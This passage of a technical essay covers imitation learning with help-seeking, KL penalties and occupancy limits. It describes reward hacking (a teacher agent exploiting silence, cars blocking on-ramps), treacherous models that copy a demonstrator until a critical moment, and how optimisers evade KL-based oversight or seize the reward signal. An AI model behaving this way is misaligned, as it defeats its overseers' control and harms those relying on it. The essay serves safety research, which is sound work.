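| Delete the database | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 0.10 |

Model C allows for a small chance of deletion, but the imitator never deletes the database on its own while any model in the top set rules it out. If Model A is the true description of the engineer, the imitation runs the tests with a total probability of $0.40 + 0.10\times0.40 = 0.44$, which is 10% more than hers. In general, as long as the true model is in the top set,

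$$\pi^i(a\mid h)\le\big(1+\theta(h)\big)\,\pi^d(a\mid h).$$

So no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator. The results about whole runs all depend on this inequality.

### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked would copy the demonstrator perfectly and be useless. The Limited Querying theorem rules this out. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true model and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

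$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta(h_{<t})^3\Big]\le K,\qquad K=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The cubes of the imitator's probability of asking at each step add up to a finite number, even over infinitely many steps, so that probability has to shrink towards zero. The imitator may still ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently. Over $T$ steps, it asks at most $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ times on average, so making the run 1,000 times longer raises the limit on queries only 100-fold.

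The cube arises because the imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it asks her, which happens with probability $\theta$. In ordinary Bayesian prediction, models that keep a substantial weight come to agree with the truth, and their squared errors have a finite sum. Learning only from these queries turns the square into a cube, which weakens the result.

All of this helps only if the imitator doesn't drop the true model from its top set. A second theorem gives the probability that the true model stays there for the whole run, however long:

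$$P\big(\text{true model in the top set at every step}\big)\ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true model's weight, which starts at $1/w$. On average, this number doesn't rise when the demonstrator picks an action, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. In the same way, a gambler in a fair game has at most one chance in a thousand of turning one pound into a thousand. If $\alpha$ is a thousandth of $w$, the true model stays in the set with probability at least 99.9%.

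### From actions to whole runs

Let $G$ be the event that the true model stays in the top set throughout. When $G$ holds, the imitator's own probability for each action is never higher than the demonstrator's, so the differences over all actions add up to exactly $\theta$. This gives a result that Cohen and colleagues call Predictive Convergence:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_{a}\big|\pi^i(0,a\mid h_{<t})-\pi^d(a\mid h_{<t})\big|\Big)^3\,\Big|\,G\Big]\le\frac{K}{1-\alpha/w}.$$

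The zero in $\pi^i(0,a\mid h_{<t})$ means that the imitator picks the action without asking. Over time its choices become the same as the demonstrator's.

This is still a result about single actions. To cover whole runs, Cohen and colleagues also assume fairness. They then show that the divergence at each step is at most $\theta$ and add up the steps with the chain rule:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi^i}_T(\cdot\mid G)\,\|\,P^{\pi^d}_T(\cdot\mid G)\big)\le\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\ln\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\Big).$$

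Because the imitator keeps learning, the limit on total divergence grows only as $T^{2/3}$, not in proportion to $T$, and the average divergence per step falls towards zero. The divergence is measured from the imitator to the demonstrator, which is the direction that ordinary training doesn't control.

### Preserving Unlikeliness

The main theorem limits the probability of an arbitrary event $E$ in a run of $T$ steps. Let $q$ be its probability when the demonstrator acts the whole time, and $p$ the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge while $G$ holds. Then

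$$p\;\le\;\frac{T^2K}{\left(\ln\dfrac{T^2K}{27\,q}-3\ln\ln\Big(1+\dfrac{T^{2/3}K^{1/3}}{3\,q^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^3}.$$

The imitator's total probability of causing $E$ is at most $p+\alpha/w$, since $G$ fails with probability at most $\alpha/w$.

The formula looks complicated, but it comes from a simpler inequality in the proof. Each step can multiply the probability of a particular history by at most $1+\theta$, so a whole run can multiply it by at most the exponential of all the values of $\theta$ added together. Limited Querying restricts that total, but only on average over all runs. The runs in which $E$ happens could be exceptional ones with far more queries than usual. If $E$ has probability $p$, the average sum of cubes in those runs can be as high as $K/p$. This leads to

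$$\ln\frac{p}{q}\;\le\;\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{p^{1/3}}.$$

If $q$ is exactly zero, $p$ must be zero too. An event that the demonstrator would never cause therefore has a probability of at most $\alpha/w$, however long the run. This is the strongest part of the guarantee, but few events have a probability of exactly zero when a person is in charge, since even a careful engineer might delete the database by accident.

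For events with a small but positive $q$, the inequality can be turned around to show how unlikely an event must be with the demonstrator for the theorem to keep it below a chosen $p$ with the imitator:

$$\ln\frac1q\;\ge\;\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{p^{1/3}}+\ln\frac1p.$$

For the same cap to hold on a run 1,000 times longer, the event's log-improbability, $\ln(1/q)$, has to be about 100 times larger. For example, an event with a chance of one in a million would need a chance of one in $10^{600}$.

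The constant $K$ weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the engineer has only two possible actions at each step, the imitation already gives the true model a weight of one half, and $\alpha$ is 0.005, so $G$ fails at most 1% of the time. Even under these very generous assumptions, $K$ is about a billion. For the theorem to cap an event's probability at $p=1\%$ over a working year of 7.2 million steps, the event would need a log-improbability of about 170 million. A run would be that unlikely if every action in it had a one in 20 billion chance. The engineer's risk of deleting the database, $10^{-9}$, has a log-improbability of only 20.7, so the theorem gives no useful limit on it even for a single step.

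Combining the run-level limit on the divergence with the previous section's inequality for events gives a similar result, but a weaker one for small $p$. The required log-improbability is proportional to $1/p$ instead of $1/p^{1/3}$, which is more than 20 times as much for a 1% cap.

### The toy experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, making four yes-or-no choices for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client has a preferred probability for each choice (1/3, 2/3 or 1), and the demonstrator samples her choices from these probabilities. A client leaves if the record of recommendations fits some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's preferred set.

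Three possible values for each of twelve probabilities give 531,441 models. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run of 32,768 steps across 20 random seeds, and no client left in any run. Clients ask for a recommendation in only three-eighths of steps on average, so the imitator made a query for about 4% of the recommendations it had to make.

The imitator was still cautious at step 1,000. The probability of one recommendation for the second client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across models in the top set, and the imitator used 0.11. By then almost all the weight was on models that put the probability at 0.22, but $\alpha$ was so small that the imitator still took into account models that were a trillion times less likely.

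The imitator did far better than its theorem guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, $K$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, and the bound on the expected number of queries in the run is about $6\times10^{19}$, or roughly $10^{15}$ times the number of steps. Part of the gap comes from the proof. When the imitator hands a decision over completely, the action has exactly the same probability as with the demonstrator, but the proof allows that probability to double.

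However, the experiment is weak evidence about harder problems. It had 60 clients, so even if each had a 5% chance of leaving, there would be about one chance in twenty of losing none. The true demonstrator was also on the list of models by construction, and the environment was fair.

### Is the demonstrator among the models?

All the theorems assume realisability, meaning that the true demonstrator's policy is in $\Pi$. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many contexts, because no computer model of a person will match the person exactly. They suggest that if the best approximation in $\Pi$ rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will probably rarely cause it too. They don't prove this, and a proof is needed because, as the previous section showed, small mismatches can add up when a model learns token by token.

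A list rich enough to contain a good model of a person is also far too large to search in practice. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their imitator is intractable and has to be approximated, so they couldn't yet test it at scale. An approximation would need its own argument that the guarantee still holds.

### Choosing $\alpha$

Designers need to know the true model's prior weight, $w$, to choose $\alpha$ well. If $\alpha$ is larger than $w$, the true model is not guaranteed to stay in the top set. If $\alpha$ is much smaller than $w$, the imitator asks for help more often and the limit on events gets looser. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but they have no general way to estimate $w$. If $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of $w$, $K$ grows as $1/w^4$, and they don't know whether a better rate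 is possible.

One remedy is to start with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision. If each decision rules out half of the wrong models' remaining weight, 20 decisions would raise the true model's weight from one in a million to about one half. But this works only if the wrong models' predictions differ from the true model's during that period. A model whose predictions differ from the demonstrator's decisions at only one step, years later, would lose no weight.

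Cohen announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a hard case for any method of this kind. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely models, only one of which is right, and $N$ decisions, each of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, just one wrong model objects to the correct action. The imitator can't know in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask about all $N$, which takes about $1/w$ queries. Christiano thought that for a model of a person, $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

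Cohen agreed that the worst-case number of queries could not be lower than this and that his own bound was worse, but he considered that case unrealistic. He argued that most wrong models would make a mistake very early, and that every such mistake would remove a large share of the weight on wrong models. In the end, the important quantity would be the weight of the true model relative to that of treacherous models, which imitate the demonstrator correctly until a critical moment and then deliberately depart from her behaviour. Christiano was less confident. He wouldn't be surprised if an accurate model took 100 more bits to specify than a treacherous one, which would make it $2^{100}$ times less likely.

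Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that lets the imitator ask less often. It covers a simplified case with two actions and deterministic models. Suppose the treacherous models have a total weight of at most $m$, and the true model has a weight of at least $w$. The imitator acts alone if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than $m$, since the treacherous models could not have produced that lead alone. It also acts alone if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise it asks. The number of queries is roughly $\log(1/m)+m/w$, so it depends on the ratio of treacherous to true weight instead of $w$ alone. Christiano accepted this for deterministic people and expected the number to depend on the square of the ratio for people whose choices vary. But he gave a significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more.

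So the practicality of the approach depends largely on this ratio, which nobody has measured. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that one kind of treacherous model deserves little weight. Christiano had suggested that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another world are producing the human-like data, with a few well-timed mistakes. Cohen and Hutter reply that those beings would have to sample the data from some distribution over interesting worlds, and that a model sampling directly from this distribution would be simpler. This is a plausible reason to expect a smaller ratio, but it applies to only one hypothesis and doesn't give a number.

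In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen also wrote that the paper's bounds could probably be made much tighter, and asked for help. Kosoy's rule suggests that he was right, at least in the simplified case.

### When is an environment fair?

An environment is fair if the probability $\mu(o_t\mid h_{<t},q_t,a_t)$ of each observation doesn't depend on $q_0,\dots,q_t$, the record of who picked each action. Cohen and colleagues require the same of the demonstrator, whose choices may depend on what has happened but not on whether she or the imitator picked the actions.

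Limited Querying, Predictive Convergence and the result about the top set hold without fairness, but the run-level limit on the divergence and Preserving Unlikeliness need it. Cohen and colleagues ask what imitation would achieve if the environment treated identical actions differently.

Real environments can easily be unfair. A colleague who knows that an AI wrote some code may review it more strictly than the engineer's own work, or may trust it too much. A client may stop answering emails after learning that a machine wrote them. Speed can also reveal an imitation, as a later section explains.

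The condition is just as demanding for the demonstrator. At each query, the engineer has to take over partly finished work that she may not have done herself. If she takes more care with her own code than with the imitation's, or asks for a day to read up on the situation, her answers depend on the query record. The theorem then no longer compares the imitation with the engineer who would have done all the work alone. The method also assumes that nothing happens until she has answered.

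### Later work without a prior over demonstrators

Later papers drop the Bayesian approach. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, but doesn't need a prior that contains the mentor. The paper instead assumes local generalisation, meaning that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably almost as safe in a similar one. The agent therefore asks when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about.

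This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor at a steady rate or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Their positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where every mistake can be repaired. Both the extra chance of a catastrophe and the rate of asking then go to zero as the run gets longer.

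This is a much better trend than in Preserving Unlikeliness, where longer runs weaken the limit. But Plaut and colleagues compare each of the agent's actions with what the mentor would do in the situation the agent has reached, whereas Cohen and colleagues compare the agent's behavior with a run in which the demonstrator acted from the start. An agent that drifted into dangerous situations and then handled them as well as the mentor would look fine by the first measure. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor always does the same thing in the same situation, which is not true of most people.

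A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), addresses the first difference by comparing the total reward of the agent with that of the mentor when both start in the same state and each goes through its own sequence of states. Some errors may be irreversible, there may be infinitely many states, and nobody resets the environment. The paper shows that the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking for help both go to zero. After an early catastrophe, the agent would lose the reward of all later steps, so such a catastrophe has to become unlikely.

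However, the rate is slow and gets worse in complicated environments. If situations vary along $n$ dimensions, the limit on the total shortfall grows with run length to the power $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$. With ten dimensions, a run 1,000 times longer allows a shortfall about 730 times larger. Fairness is also built into the model, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. These papers therefore relax realisability and remove the need to choose $\alpha$, but they require a measure of similarity and a learnable class of mentors instead.

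### The same number of steps

Both sides of the Preserving Unlikeliness theorem refer to runs of $T$ steps, so it is a step-matched outcome bound. For the engineer's accelerated year, $q$ is the probability that she would cause the event in 31.5 billion seconds of work, so the theorem doesn't rule out the imitation reading all the company's code.

Speed affects the theorem's requirement only through the number of steps, $T$. At 1,000 times the speed over the same working hours, $T$ is 1,000 times larger, and the required log-improbability is about 100 times larger. But if the engineer's risk of deleting the database is the same in every hour of work, doing 1,000 times as much work raises her total risk from one in a billion to one in a million, and her log-improbability falls from 20.7 to 13.8.

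Cohen and Hutter also make an informal argument about outcomes that doesn't use the theorem. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, but a highly advanced imitator should imitate people well.

The argument has some force for a system that works at human speed for a human lifetime, because there is a long record of what people do in that time. It has less force for a system that goes through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. Nobody on record has taken control of humanity within a normal lifespan, but the record doesn't show what a person would or could do with a thousand years of work while everyone else had one year.

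## What happens when a system optimises while staying close to human behaviour?

A system that pursues a goal while constrained to stay close to human behaviour deviates from that behaviour where doing so changes the result most. A system that only imitates people deviates wherever training left an error, and most of those errors don't affect the result. An amount of deviation that is safe in an imitator can therefore be unsafe in an optimiser.

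With a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ nats per second of work, the engineer's imitation had at most about a 0.06% chance of deleting the customer database in a working year. Suppose developers train the imitation further to make database queries faster, with a flawed reward that favours an empty database because it answers instantly. Suppose also that the engineer's own one-in-a-billion risk of deleting the database accrues evenly over the year, at about $1.4\times10^{-16}$ per second. The best policy for this reward within the tolerance raises the risk to about $8\times10^{-11}$ per second, which adds up to the full 0.06% over the working year. If the same policy runs at 1,000 times human speed for a calendar year, it deletes the database with a probability of about 92%, although its behaviour never diverges from hers by more than a billionth of a nat in any second of work.

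### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models use a looser version of this arrangement. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts people's judgements. That model makes mistakes, and a system can learn to exploit them, which is known as reward hacking. To discourage it, developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

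$$\mathbb E[U(\pi)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $U$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the base policy (the model before this training), and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of divergence. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls this kind of penalty the most common way to mitigate reward hacking. Some developers instead adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target.

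The base policy has learned to predict text written mostly by people, so the penalty looks like a bound on how far the system can depart from human behaviour.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues examine what the KL penalty guarantees when the base policy only imitates a trusted person. A finite KL divergence from the person herself would exclude everything she would never do. A limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, can be much worse. Even if the base policy copied her perfectly, the only actions to become more likely would be those that maximise the reward.

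But the penalty applies to the system's divergence from the imitation, and two small divergences do not guarantee a small one overall. Even if the optimised system stays close to the imitation, and training has brought the imitation close to the engineer, the system's divergence from her can be infinite, as it was for the imitation that sometimes deleted the database.

Their main theorem describes how an optimiser could exploit this gap. The optimiser stays close to an ideal Bayesian imitator, $\xi$, which considers every computable rule for predicting the next action. Each rule starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits, so simpler rules start with more weight. The imitator then updates these weights on a record of what trusted people did. In the theorem, $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$, and $E$ is an event that has never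 happened in the history so far.

The proof pairs each rule $\nu$ with a second rule $\nu'$. Until $E$ happens, $\nu'$ makes the same predictions as $\nu$. Afterwards, it predicts whatever actions earn a reward above a threshold $v$, which can be as close to the maximum as desired. The program for $\nu'$ is only $\Delta$ bits longer, with

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d,$$

because it has to describe the reward, the event, a number that the search for a good policy needs, and the search itself, which takes a small constant $d$. So $\nu'$ starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight of $\nu$. The record can't change this ratio, since the two rules agree about everything that has happened so far. When $E$ occurs, at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the imitator's prediction is therefore already on the reward-seeking behaviour. A system that switches to that behaviour pays at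 most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats for the rest of the run, however long it lasts. (The theorem itself states a slightly looser constant.)

The event needs to be new and easy to describe. A forty-year career contains about 288 million seconds of work, so at one step per second, no record of one engineer includes a billionth step. An accelerated imitation of her takes its billionth step within twelve days. A fast system therefore reaches unprecedented events quickly, even when nothing unusual happens in the company.

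More training data helps very little. As the record gets longer, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after enormous amounts of recorded driving.

The theorem shows that a policy can earn almost the highest reward while diverging little from the imitator, but not that training will find such a policy. It implies danger only if such a high reward is a bad sign, for example because the surest way to earn it is to take control of the reward signal. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators. As a remedy, the paper proposes measuring divergence from the help-seeking imitator described in the previous section, because that imitator avoids giving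 an action more probability than the demonstrator would.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat. The unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher earned that score as its reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens.

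The usual fixed penalty per token did not work well. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, but a larger one kept the agent from learning anything. The experiments therefore used a network designed so that it could not exceed a total KL budget for the whole chat, with agents trained on budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a limit of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each. The teacher used much of its limit on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which added divergence only once and made room for more empty replies before the chat ended. With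 a limit of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't make that switch or reliably get empty replies, but it still used nearly all of its limit moving towards silence.

In paired comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's transcripts over the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time. The optimised teachers were also usually simpler and more predictable.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, their agent, which did this, was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people whose text the model had learned to predict.

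The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because its agent had learned too little. The reward was deliberately crude. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's premise that high-reward policies are simple, because silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns. It does show that an agent can steer a base model into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce, and that continuing the pattern then adds little KL divergence.

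### Total budgets and per-token budgets

The silent teacher also shows why average divergence per token is a poor measure of safety. The divergence from switching to silence comes at the start, and a longer chat only adds more silence. A budget of 10 nats averages about 0.04 nats per token in a chat of 256 tokens and 0.02 in a chat twice as long, but the lower average doesn't mean the system is closer to the base model. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the chats and kept the total budget the same, empty messages were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to consider total KL divergence instead of divergence per token.

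For the engineer's imitation, a budget of 10 nats over the accelerated year averages about $3\times10^{-10}$ nats per step, a third of the per-step tolerance assumed so far. The full 10 nats is still enough to make an event with a one in 22,000 chance certain.

Per-step divergences add up over a run, so a penalty on the divergence in each state is equivalent to one on whole trajectories if there is no discounting (later steps count as much as earlier ones), as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes. A per-token penalty is therefore harmless in itself if developers add it up over the whole run and know how long the run will be. A hard cap on every step also prevents a sudden large departure at one moment, which a total budget allows. But as the database example showed, it doesn't prevent many small departures in the same direction.

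Training for tasks with many turns seems to move systems a long way in total. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents before and after reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the trained agent's actions had an average surprisal (minus the logarithm of an action's probability under the base model) of 12.20. The base model's own actions averaged 10.25, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. The paper also sums, over each successful run, the logarithm of how much more likely the trained agent was than the base model to produce the run's output. This total was about 228 for the trained agent's runs and 26 for the base model's.

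The first measure covers only actions, while the second also includes the agent's written reasoning before it acts, so some of the contrast may come from the reasoning. Even so, 228 nats is more than ten times the 20.7 nats that could make a one-in-a-billion event certain. The trained agents were also no better at each step. In matched situations, the trained agent chose better than the base model only 42.8% of the time in a grid puzzle and 46.8% in a coding exercise. Its advantage came mainly after errors, when it chose better in about two-thirds of cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training improved how reliably the agents combine plausible actions into long runs.

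Methods for training such agents often limit a different divergence, the one between successive versions of the policy. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that capping this divergence at $\delta$ nats per token caps it at $L\delta$ for a turn of up to $L$ tokens. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for fine-tuning teams of language models, converts limits on the per-token divergence between successive policies into bounds on the shift in their occupancy measure. These limits make each update stable but don't keep the system close to human behaviour. If each update can change a single decision by at most 0.01 nats, about twenty updates can still make a one-in-a-billion action almost certain.

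### Limits on actions and limits on situations

A limit can apply to a system's choices or to the situations it gets into. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for limiting the situations. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true goal in the situations that the base policy meets, and they define reward hacking as a system trained on the proxy doing worse on the true goal than the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation with some autonomous cars, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times because higher speeds go with shorter journey times when people drive normally. A system trained only on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway moved freely and the others never arrived.

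Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy, $R$ the true reward and $r$ their correlation under the base policy. $J$ is a policy's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, and $\mu_\pi$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$. Their first theorem is

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

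The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}-1$ over the situations and actions that occur under $\pi$, so it is large when the system often reaches situations or takes actions that are very rare under the base policy. Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

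The second theorem shows that for almost any penalty on the divergence between action distributions, there is an environment where a policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. The proof uses a good state from which the system occasionally slips permanently into a bad state, where the proxy wrongly gives a higher reward. Suppose the base policy slips with a probability of one in a million per step, and the horizon is about a million steps. A policy that slips twice as often differs from the base policy by only $4\times10^{-7}$ nats at each step in the good state. But of the time it spends in the two states, the share spent in the good state falls from a half to a third.

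The penalty in this theorem is an average over steps, so it shrinks as the horizon gets longer, even though the total divergence in the example stays at a few tenths of a nat. This result and the advice to count total divergence therefore address the same mistake. Limiting the KL divergence of the whole run also limits the KL divergence between occupancy measures, because the situations a system meets are part of the run. The reverse does not hold, since a system could meet familiar situations in an unfamiliar order.

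Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of limit in several environments. In one, a system gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Under a limit on actions, the system gave slightly less insulin at each decision, and blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

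| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | $\chi^2$ limit on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In glucose control, the limit on actions prevented the disaster but left patients no better off than under the base policy, while the limit on occupancy achieved most of the possible gain. In traffic control, both limits worked well. A designer who can't observe the true reward can't find the best penalty strength by testing different values, but occupancy limits did well over a wider range of strengths. They are harder to apply because an occupancy measure can't be computed directly for a complex environment.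 Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a second network to distinguish the system's situations from the base policy's, and used its outputs to estimate the divergence.

### Why chat training hides the difference

The two kinds of limit are the same for a chatbot that answers one message at a time. Each episode consists of a prompt $s$, drawn from a fixed collection with probability $\mu_0(s)$, and one complete response $a$. The occupancy measure is then $\mu_0(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ for the trained system and $\mu_0(s)\,\pi_0(a\mid s)$ for the base policy. Dividing one by the other cancels $\mu_0(s)$ and leaves only the ratio of action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s)$, so the two limits match for KL, $\chi^2$ and every other $f$-divergence.

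The success of KL penalties in chat training is therefore weak evidence that they will work for systems that act over many turns. The two measures differ once a response affects what the system sees next, for example when it runs a command or continues a conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this would happen as developers trained agents on multi-turn conversations and tool use.

Robots already act over many steps, and robotics research was still using limits on each state in late 2025. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) train robot arms while a person occasionally takes over. They first require the robot's policy in every state to stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy learned from the person's actions. This condition has the same form as a per-step bound. KL divergence has no upper limit, which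 makes it difficult to optimise, so they instead require the robot's action in each state to lie within a certain number of the person's standard deviations from the person's average action.

The limit is tight where the person always does the same thing and loose where the person is inconsistent, which tends to happen in states that demand precision. The robot is meant to outperform its teacher in those states. Training reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time the previous leading method needed. For safety, though, the limit would be weakest where precision matters most. The person also provides no data for states that only the robot reaches, so in those states the limit depends on a guess about what the person would do.

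### When good and bad changes are equally far away

An occupancy limit is based on how far a system has moved from its reference, and a large improvement may require moving as far as a harmful shortcut does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. In one, diamonds are worth 1 point and rocks cost 1, but a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10.

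For each world they trained a safe reference policy in a version without the shortcut, a hacking policy on the flawed reward and an ideal policy on the true reward. Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_O$ be the observed rewards of these three policies, and let $D_H$ and $D_O$ be the divergences of the hacking and ideal policies' occupancy measures from the reference. If hacking is further from the reference than the ideal, the penalised objective ranks the ideal policy first only if the penalty strength $\lambda$ satisfies

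$$\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O}<\lambda<\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}.$$

A weaker penalty favours hacking, and a stronger one favours staying with the reference policy. If the ideal policy is almost as far from the reference as the hacking policy, the minimum penalty needed to discourage hacking becomes very large, and there may be no penalty strength that favours the ideal policy.

The search for a suitable $\lambda$ covered ten training runs per world, with two divergences and two ways of making the policies random. In nine of the sixteen combinations, none of the ten runs had a suitable $\lambda$. No run in the world with diamonds and rocks had one. In the most favourable world, where the agent can cut through a forbidden square when no supervisor is present, 40% to 100% of the runs had one.

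These results are consistent with the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, which guarantees only that a system does no worse than the base policy under certain conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments better policies exist but their bound can't certify any improvement. Opryshko and colleagues ranked finished policies but did not train a system with an occupancy penalty, and such training might produce a policy between the reference and the ideal. Opryshko and colleagues also propose an alternative method, which accepts a new experience only if learning from it would not lower the agent's current estimate of its future reward. The studies use different versions of the tomato-watering world and different reference policies. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, an occupancy limit easily beat the base policy, while in the other, a suitable penalty strength existed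 in at most 30% of the runs.

The disagreement is mostly about how much useful improvement is possible under a limit on departing from human behaviour. This matters for a system meant to be both human-bounded and much more productive than a person. If an AI that imitates the engineer does work that no engineer has time to do, it will spend most of its time in situations she never meets. A limit tight enough to keep it out of those situations also prevents the useful work.

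### Rewards with heavy tails

Even under a KL limit, a high reward may also fail to indicate high true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards equal to the true value plus an error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while achieving no more true value than the base policy does.

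Suppose the base policy earns a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ on each task. A policy that instead earns a reward above a million on one task in 100,000 raises the average reward by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.0003 nats per task. Earning a reward above a billion on one task in 100 million gives the same gain with a divergence of less than a millionth of a nat. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the probability of extreme rewards falls so fast that the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

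In this example, a worker who does one task per working minute would encounter about one such extreme reward a year at human speed. A system running around the clock at 1,000 times that speed would encounter more than 5,000. The divergence per task would stay tiny, but the total divergence would be about 150,000 nats, so a budget on the total would rule this out.

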